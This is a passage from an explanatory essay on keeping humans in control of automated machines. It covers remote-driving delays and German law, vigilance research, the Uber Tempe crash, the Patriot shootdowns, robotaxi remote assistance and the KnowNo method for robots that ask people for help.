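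A study's findings also depend on what it measures. Average speed can stay the same while the driver works harder or has more near misses, and in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, a shorter completion time was a sign of lost control. A study of a few dozen people can detect poor steering, but it will rarely include enough crashes to establish that a delay is safe. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore weak support for putting an operator in charge of a car among pedestrians.

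Anyone assessing a remote-driving service should ask for the total delay between turning the steering wheel and seeing the vehicle respond, measured on the roads and at the speeds the service will use. The longest delays are more informative than the average. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a test of 4G mobile networks in US city traffic that found an average network delay of 82 milliseconds, but also an OECD report of values up to 358 milliseconds in the United States.

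### Remote surgery

Surgeons work under delays similar to those in the driving experiments. In 2001, Jacques Marescaux used a robot controlled from New York to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The total delay averaged about 155 milliseconds, and the team had estimated beforehand that the operation would be safe up to about 330. Xu and colleagues later had 16 people use surgical controls in a simulator with delays of 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers judged delays up to 200 milliseconds ideal and 300 suitable. They thought 400 to 500 might be acceptable but tiring, and advised against operating at 800 or more.

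Distance sets a minimum delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every 1,000 kilometres adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip. In June 2024, a surgeon in Rome removed the prostate of a patient in Beijing with a round-trip network delay of 135 milliseconds. The cities are about 8,100 kilometres apart, so better equipment could not have cut the delay below 81 milliseconds. A year later, Vipul Patel, in Orlando, Florida, operated on a prostate patient in Luanda, Angola, about 11,000 kilometres away.

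A delay that is safe in these operations may not be safe in a car. A surgeon can hold the instruments still and wait for the delayed video, and tissue usually moves far less than traffic does. A team beside the patient can also step in if the link fails. Remote surgery also differs from approving a plan that a surgical robot then carries out, because the surgeon makes each movement and can stop before the next one.

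### What predictive displays can restore

Software can hide part of a delay by showing the operator where the vehicle probably is now. It estimates the position from the commands the operator has sent and how the vehicle usually responds to them. It can then shift the latest camera picture to match or draw the estimated position on it. Lim and colleagues describe one approach that uses machine learning to predict the camera image. Another approach recalculates the picture's perspective, which significantly reduced the mismatch between the delayed image and what the operator should be seeing.

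In the delay model, a perfect prediction of the vehicle's own motion would remove the network's share of τ from steering, but not the operator's reaction time. Prediction should help most when the car has to pass between stationary objects, because the computer can work out how their positions in the picture change as the car moves.

A predictive display cannot show anything that happened after the latest picture left the vehicle. If a child has just stepped out from behind a van, the operator will not see the child until a new picture arrives, however good the software is. The problem is smaller, but still present, for people already in view. A cyclist at 5 metres a second travels 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. The software can assume that the cyclist will keep going straight, but the cyclist may turn or stop.

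The display also cannot make a brake command arrive sooner, so it helps more with steering than with deciding whether it is safe to go. If its predictions look as real as the camera images, the operator may trust a gap that no longer exists. Operators need to be able to tell the predicted parts of the picture from those a camera recorded.

### Germany's limit on delay

Germany has made the link between speed and delay a legal rule. Its ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), defines *Fahrtverzug* as the distance in metres that a vehicle covers without the remote driver's control because of the delay in data transmission. An English version of the draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), translates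 the word as "travel delay". The ordinance came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030.

The calculation is simply speed multiplied by total delay. The table gives the results for several speeds.

| Speed | Distance in 0.2 s | Distance in 0.3 s | Distance in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.9 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 2.5 m | 4.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
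| 80 km/h | 4.4 m | 6.7 m | 11.1 m |

The final ordinance limits glass-to-glass latency and command latency to a combined 0.2 seconds unless additional safety measures apply. Command latency is the time from the control's signal at the operator's station to the command's arrival at the vehicle's steering, brakes or motor. The limit therefore covers the delay in sending video to the remote driver and commands back to the vehicle, but not the driver's reaction time or the vehicle's response to the command.

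This is a demanding target for a mobile network. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite remote-driving software from the Technical University of Munich with a glass-to-glass latency of 150 to 200 milliseconds over 4G. A system with that latency would have at most 50 milliseconds left for its commands.

The car may keep driving when the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, but the control station must warn the driver and display a lower speed. At that speed, the car would travel no further during the longer delay than it previously did in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds at 50 km/h, the new speed is 40 km/h. Ji and colleagues' advice to halve the speed when the delay doubles follows the same principle. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds once the car has slowed to 40 km/h, the system calculates again from there and displays 32 km/h, so the displayed speed keeps falling if the link stays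 poor. The driver has to slow the car and must take the surrounding traffic into account.

The rules in the Bundesgesetzblatt also address drivers who do not notice a delay. The control station must show the current total delay, the vehicle's path and its stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the delay. A remotely driven vehicle may not exceed 80 km/h. If the vehicle loses a connection it needs, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The driver and any passengers must have an emergency switch that makes the vehicle do the same.

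### Remote driving on public roads

Even with a good link, remote driving takes practice. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied trainee drivers at Vay, a company that drives cars remotely in Las Vegas. The trainees drove on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h), in daylight and dry weather, with a safety driver in the car. Over 14,292 kilometres, the safety drivers corrected the trainees' mistakes 183 times, or about 1.3 times per 100 kilometres. Most of these would have inconvenienced other road users or broken a minor traffic rule. Two would probably have damaged the car.

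The trainees improved fastest in their first 400 kilometres. Braking remained difficult, and 11 of 19 Vay remote drivers surveyed called it a challenge because they could not feel the car slowing down and found it hard to judge distance and speed on a screen. Shortening the delay would not solve either problem. The results come from Vay, which has a commercial interest in remote driving and employed one of the two researchers, but they are among the few from ordinary traffic, where drivers also have to deal with other people's mistakes.

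Some companies design their vehicles without remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's remote staff can advise its driverless lorries but cannot drive them. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave Markey a similar answer. Delay matters less here because the vehicle keeps driving itself while it waits for advice.

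Tesla allows direct remote control of its robotaxis, but an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. During a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moves 27 centimetres at 2 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. These limits leave the operator free to stop and look again. They suit a short manoeuvre, such as moving a stranded car out of a traffic lane, but would not suit a journey through a city.

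### Direct control and the four questions

At low speed, a remote driver has enough time to use judgment. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds and the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier car example, a car needs about 10 metres to stop for a hazard at 16 km/h (10 mph), compared with 41 metres at 50 km/h. On a city street, a driver can see 10 metres of clear road far more often than 41 metres.

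The cameras, the screen and the quality of the link determine whether a remote driver has the necessary facts. A driver in direct control has watched the road from the start, which is an advantage over someone who joins only when the machine signals for help. Even so, a remote driver knows less than a person in the car would, as the braking problems at Vay show. The driver can foresee the result of a command if the delay is short, steady and visible on the screen. If the delay varies without warning, the driver can't predict when a movement of the wheel will take effect.

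While the connection works, a remote driver can easily refuse an action by braking or not moving off. If the connection fails, the driver can no longer do either, and the car has to follow a stopping procedure that its designers chose in advance. Even the most direct form of human control therefore relies on an automatic response that somebody approved earlier.

Direct control can pass the test at low speed and over a good link. It applies a person's judgment to every movement, but it takes all of that person's attention. German law forbids a remote driver to drive two vehicles at once. The law firm CMS, in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, reads the ordinance as allowing one person to monitor several automated vehicles as long as they actively drive only one at a time. If two vehicles need a driver at once, one has to wait.

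## Keeping a person ready to take over, veto or stop

A standby supervisor watches while the machine controls itself, and steps in only when something goes wrong. Safety drivers in test cars work this way, as do many control-room operators and air-defence crews. The job seems easier than remote driving, which requires concentrating on one vehicle for the whole journey.

### What happens if the supervisor does nothing

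Standby covers three different jobs. The table sets them beside consent, in which the machine waits for approval.

| Arrangement | What the person has to do | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Notice a problem, or respond to a request, and control the machine | The machine carries on, or stops if its designers provided for that |
| Vetoing | Reject an announced action before a timer runs out | The machine carries out the action |
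| Pressing stop | Halt the machine, without having to control it afterwards | The machine carries on |
| Consenting | Approve a proposed action | The machine does not act |

Consent and veto are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the supervisor doesn't respond, even because they have fallen asleep, the machine does not act when it needs consent, but goes ahead when the supervisor only has a veto.

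The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Its supervisor is looking away for a third of the proposals and catches 8 in 10 of the harmful ones they see. If the machine needs consent, unseen proposals wait until the supervisor looks back, and 2 harmful actions go ahead. If it acts unless vetoed, nearly 5 go ahead. But requiring consent also delays about 330 harmless actions, and a supervisor who is asked to approve 1,000 actions may start agreeing out of habit.

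Some machines have to act too quickly to wait for human approval. In 2003, after Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft, the US Air Force required its specific authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that procedure, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat.

A veto timer is a compromise, and its length is easy to misjudge. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from a US advocacy group, would have Congress guarantee people at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for time-critical defences. But the timer starts when the announcement appears, which may be some time before anyone sees it. If a supervisor glances at the screen every 10 seconds, half of all 5-second timers will run out between glances, and the rest will leave an average of 2.5 seconds to read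 the announcement, decide and respond.

### Attention during a long watch

Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of this problem at the request of the Royal Air Force. In experiments published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

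Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, reproduces three early sets of results from watches with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 per cent in one and from around 70 to just over 50 per cent in the other two.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at distinguishing a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. If both fall, the watcher has probably become more cautious. A third possibility, that the watcher has stopped looking, produces much the same figures. The cause matters when designing a remedy, because a camera can detect when a supervisor looks away, but not when the supervisor sees a fault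 and hesitates to report it.

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun that found this by varying the proportion of displays containing a signal from 2 to 36 per cent. Someone supervising a machine that almost never fails sees signals at a rate at or below the bottom of that range.

People often get slower at noticing signals during a long watch, but not always. In an FAA experiment, 48 men watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Those with 4 or 8 targets showed no decline, while those with 16 took longer and longer to notice signals. But each man had ten signals to find every half-hour, far more than the supervisor of a reliable machine can expect.

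### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a fully alert supervisor may be unable to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including handling the emergencies nobody knew how to automate. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but also took examples from aircraft.

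The first difficulty is keeping operators in practice. Physical skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of corrections, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. Such an operator can set the process swinging, much as a remote driver does by overcorrecting for the delay. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's commands are causing the swings. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary operation.

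Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once must rely on minimal information.

Bainbridge's objection to monitoring is harder to answer. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The person monitoring it therefore can't check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

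Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested part of this argument in 2000 with a simulation of a remotely operated robot that handled nuclear materials. They varied how much of the task was automated and made the automation fail occasionally. More automation improved performance while it worked. When it failed, operators understood the situation better and performed better by hand if the level of automation had kept them involved.

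### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, while one employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

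| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; the system predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no conflict | Looking down |
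| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; begins a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Pause continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Pause ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

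The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber's engineers called the one-second pause "action suppression". They were worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they used the pause to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control. The car travelled about 19 metres during the pause. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the system would not brake hard if doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

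An attentive person would have had time to act. At the first radar detection, the woman was about 107 metres ahead and in clear view. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 22 metres. By the calculation used earlier for time budgets, this left 4.3 seconds to start braking, and a surprised driver typically needs 1.5 seconds. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

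The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash, but the system's records showed no interaction with the tablet at that point.

Mackworth's decline over time does not explain all of this, because the operator's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came only about a quarter of an hour into the 39-minute drive. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a drop in vigilance when a system seems to need no help. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

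Uber had removed much of the oversight that might have caught the problem. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the operator so that it could run more cars. Managers said they spot-checked video of operators infrequently, usually after someone reported a violation. Those checks still found 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

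The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its software drove, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement without a driver's help. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result, but the simulations suggest that automatic braking could have done far more in the last two seconds than the person at the wheel to prevent the collision or reduce its force.

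### The Patriot shootdowns

The supervisor in Tempe wasn't looking, but the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 were watching their displays.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the air-defence crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

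The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, longer than almost any driver gets in the takeover experiments, but they lacked the information they needed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

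The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile but does not give the firing mode. The mode is clearer in the second shootdown, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before a missile could launch. This in effect added a consent step to a system that fired unless someone vetoed it.

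Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the display. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher could fire, so the director had unknowingly consented to a launch. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile where the radar had placed one, but it did find the F/A-18.

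Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence to justify an abort. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The training had built trust without teaching crews when to withhold it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, but that this never reached operator training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. Skills had also faded, much as Bainbridge predicted. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes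 Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

Coalition flights far outnumbered missiles, so trusting the display was a less reasonable rule than it would have been under heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic-missile engagements in 30 days. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the alarms would have been wrong.

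Patriot's automation worked against the missiles it was built to stop. The Defense Science Board found that the system engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended, and that none caused damage or deaths. But two of the 11 engagements by US units destroyed friendly aircraft. The Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control.

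### What can keep a supervisor ready

Both cases involved bad management, and a defender of standby supervision could fairly blame Uber and the Army more than the role itself. Some experiments support this view. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline in attention. Urging people to concentrate had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and kept responses faster.

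Uber required a break after four and a half hours of continuous driving and recommended one every two and a half hours, but attention in the laboratory was already slipping within half an hour. Shorter spells are easy to arrange, although they would not have prevented a distraction that began in the first 15 minutes.

Driver monitoring deals with that problem more directly. A camera tracks the driver's eyes or head, and if the driver looks away for too long, the car responds in stages, perhaps with a light, then a sound, and finally by slowing down. In the three minutes before the Tempe crash, an alarm set to sound after three seconds of looking down would have gone off seven times.

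The final alarm would have sounded about three seconds before impact, with the car 56 metres away. If the operator had braked 1.5 seconds after the alarm, she would have had about 26 metres left and needed 22 to stop. This estimate is favourable because people returning from a distraction often take longer to react, but even late braking would have reduced the impact. She had responded to a sound earlier in the trip, taking control within three seconds of a warning that the system was disengaging.

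The Patriot crews needed practice in doubting their display. An eye-tracking camera would not have helped them, because they were already looking at the display, which was wrong but showed no uncertainty. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions if that was impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on.

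By 2017, instructors were teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley reported that the courses were not much longer and that crews still made similar mistakes when tests did not follow the script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned the Army against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so he is not a neutral judge, but the shootdowns supported his warnings.

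After the crash, Uber changed the car as well as improving supervision. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on, and capped the speed at 25 mph. According to the NTSB, the company saw no increase in false alarms at that speed. A supervisor's lapses then mattered less because the car could brake on its own.

### When a stop button is useful

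Pressing a stop button takes less skill than taking over, because the person has to recognise that something is wrong but does not need to know the right manoeuvre or have practised it recently. The button is useful only if harm develops slowly enough for someone to notice and press it, and if the machine is safe once stopped.

A warehouse robot carrying the wrong pallet at walking pace usually meets both conditions. The robot arm discussed earlier fails the first, because it has 0.3 seconds to start braking when a hand is 0.4 metres away. A humanoid balancing on one leg fails the second if the stop button simply cuts the power, but it could pass if the button made it put its foot down before switching off. The person pressing the button needs to know which of these it does.

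Bainbridge argued that manual shutdown of an industrial plant is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures that develop over intermediate times, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking.

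She also thought that the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and has little downside. The button is then a back-up for trouble that a person can recognise but the sensors cannot, such as a robot cleaning a room where someone is asleep.

### How the three roles fare in the test

Taking over demands more of a person than vetoing or stopping. At high speed, there usually isn't enough time to take over unless the supervisor has been watching continuously, and the evidence shows that supervisors can't be relied on to do that. Takeover can work for a slow machine, or for one that gives ample warning and stops by itself if nobody responds. The person also needs recent practice, because someone who can't predict how the machine will respond to the controls can't take over reliably, even with plenty of time.

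A veto can work if the timer allows for how often the supervisor looks at the display, as well as for reading and deciding, and if the announcement includes the evidence behind the proposed action. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, at least as long as any timer discussed here, but their display showed them a label and no reason to doubt it. The tactical director in the second shootdown failed for a different reason, because he did not know what his order would set off.

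The main strength of a stop button is that the person can predict what pressing it will do, provided that stopping always has the same safe result. Its main weakness is that nothing prompts the person to press it, so they have to recognize the need to stop on their own. The person can also refuse an action only by halting the machine, and somebody still has to decide what it should do next.

If a machine can safely wait, its designers should make it ask for consent before acting rather than rely on a person to take over, veto or stop it. For example, if a delivery robot can stand at the kerb for a minute without harm, a supervisor who has looked away will only delay it by that minute.

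## Letting the machine ask a person when it is unsure

Companies that run driverless vehicles use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer questions that the software sends only when it is unsure. This avoids swamping people with requests for consent. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend.

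If the software asks for help when it is unsure, nobody has to keep up the kind of watch that failed in Tempe. But software can be wrong without detecting any uncertainty, so it won't ask for help. When it does ask, a person who hasn't been watching can still answer wrongly or too late.

### A request from start to finish

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote staff work. Their letters to him describe broadly the same procedure.

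1. The vehicle meets something its software finds ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a crawl before sending a request. Waymo's may keep driving, and may send one even when the software could confidently proceed.
2. A dispatch program assigns the request to someone. Waymo's picks a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. Tesla's staff can't connect to a car until the program assigns them one.
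3. The person sees the question and views from the vehicle. Motional's staff get the outside cameras and sensors, but not the cabin, along with the car's proposed plan. Zoox's staff also see what the car intends to do.
4. The person answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The onboard software checks the reply against the vehicle's surroundings at that moment. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
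6. The vehicle acts, and the company keeps a record of the exchange.

Companies differ in how much authority they give a person's answer. May Mobility's staff can approve a choice the vehicle proposes that may take it outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This is consent, because the person's answer widens what the vehicle may do. Waymo describes its agents as supplying data or advice, which the car may use or reject. Tesla's staff can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at the very low speeds described earlier.

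The companies also plan for when nobody replies. Interiano told Markey that Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the motorway. A Motional car stays stopped, and the company may send someone to it. Waymo wrote that its software keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

That description does not fit every request. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) less than three weeks before its letter, Waymo (2026) explained that a car asking for confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until an agent responds. Only some of Waymo's questions are therefore optional, and anyone assessing a remote-assistance service needs to know which questions make the car wait, because a waiting car can block a street.

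Where the vehicle waits also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that there should be a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's scale of driving automation, which relies on a person to take over. Waymo classes its system as level 4, which doesn't rely on a person to take over.

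### Published delays and secret request rates

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compiles the delays the companies disclosed in their letters and later correspondence. The figures cover only transmission, not the time a person takes to read the question and reply. A dash means the office gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
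| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff in the Philippines | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Markey's office worries that delays like these could be dangerous, and cites the 300-millisecond limit from research on remote driving. That limit applies to steering, not to advice. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and most of that must be spent reading, thinking and typing. Even the 0.5 seconds a signal takes to travel to the Philippines and back is a small part of the total.

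The onboard check is meant to catch answers based on an outdated picture. Zoox told Markey that its vehicles would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is really there.

The total time to an answer, especially when conditions are poor, would be more useful to know, as would the number of requests. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. May Mobility argued that companies count these sessions differently, so comparisons could be misleading. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number is not very informative because cars cancel so many of their requests. It reported that requests per mile have fallen over time.

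Motional reported that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6 per cent by 2026. This suggests that the software improved at that task, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

The companies' objection has some merit, since a cautious car that often requests help may be safer than one that takes more risks and rarely does. But their refusal means outsiders cannot tell how busy the staff are, or whether an assistant gets a difficult question twice an hour or approves the same harmless manoeuvre all day.

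### When asking is worth the cost

A machine should ask when the answer is likely to save more than the question costs. Let *p* be the chance that the machine makes a mistake by itself and *h* the chance that it makes one after asking a person. *L* is the cost of the mistake, and *c* is the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. The machine should ask if

(*p* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

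Suppose a delivery robot cannot tell which of two doors is the customer's. A wrong delivery costs £10, asking staff costs 20 pence, and staff choose the wrong door 1 time in 100. The robot should ask if its own chance of choosing the wrong door is above 3 per cent.

If people never made mistakes, *h* would be zero and the machine would only have to compare *p* × *L* with *c*. Human error matters most when decisions are dangerous. If a mistake is 100,000 times as bad as asking a question, it is worth asking a person who is even slightly more reliable than the machine. But if the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the person once in 200, asking makes a machine that simply obeys the answer more dangerous.

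The rule leaves out a third choice: waiting without asking. A car facing a stopped school bus can stay where it is until the bus moves off and lose perhaps a minute, but waiting is a poor choice for a car in the middle of a junction.

The value of *c* also depends on how many cars are waiting. One car's question at a quiet time takes a few seconds of somebody's work, but when hundreds of cars are already waiting, each new question also delays the cars behind it in the queue. A threshold that suits a small fleet can therefore be wrong for a large one.

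### Setting the threshold with KnowNo

The quantity *p* is hard to estimate because a model's confidence scores can be far from its real success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. KnowNo tests the model's confidence scores against examples before relying on them.

A robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may find a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice list, including "none of these", and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards the options below a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

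The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns uncertain predictions into sets containing the right answer at a chosen rate. The designer picks an acceptable failure rate, ε, and collects *N* example tasks for which people have marked the correct option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score *q* at position *k*, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

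With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15 per cent, *k* is 341. Suppose the 341st score is 0.93, which makes the threshold 0.07. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal one 0.25, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.96 and 0.03, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The guarantee holds because, if the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the *N* + 1 positions among them. The chance that it lands at or below position *k* is therefore at least *k*/(*N* + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. When it does, the correct option is on the list. For a task with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole sequence by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the complete task.

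Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real robots, including a mobile robot in an office kitchen. It met the chosen success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with, some of which used the model's probabilities without adjusting them.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples, and on a busy street they easily might not. The rate is also an average over tasks, so a robot could do very well on common requests and badly on rare ones while still meeting its target. It is an average over possible sets of examples too, so a particular robot's true rate can differ from the target. With 400 examples and a target of 85 per cent, the true rate will usually lie between about 81 and 88 per cent.

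KnowNo also assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list. If people choose wrongly in a fraction *h* of the tasks, the failure rate can rise from ε to as much as ε + *h*. The method uses a single failure rate for all mistakes, so putting an object on the wrong shelf counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A designer who wants to treat these mistakes differently needs to set separate thresholds or add the cost rule.

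Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Introspective Planning* (Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac, 2024) had the language model look up worked examples of similar ambiguous or unsafe requests before scoring its options, which reduced unnecessary questions. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses whatever feedback people give to adjust the threshold while the robot works, so the robot can ask more often when the behaviour people want from it has changed. Neither method protects the robot from a person who misreads the situation.

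### The school bus in Austin

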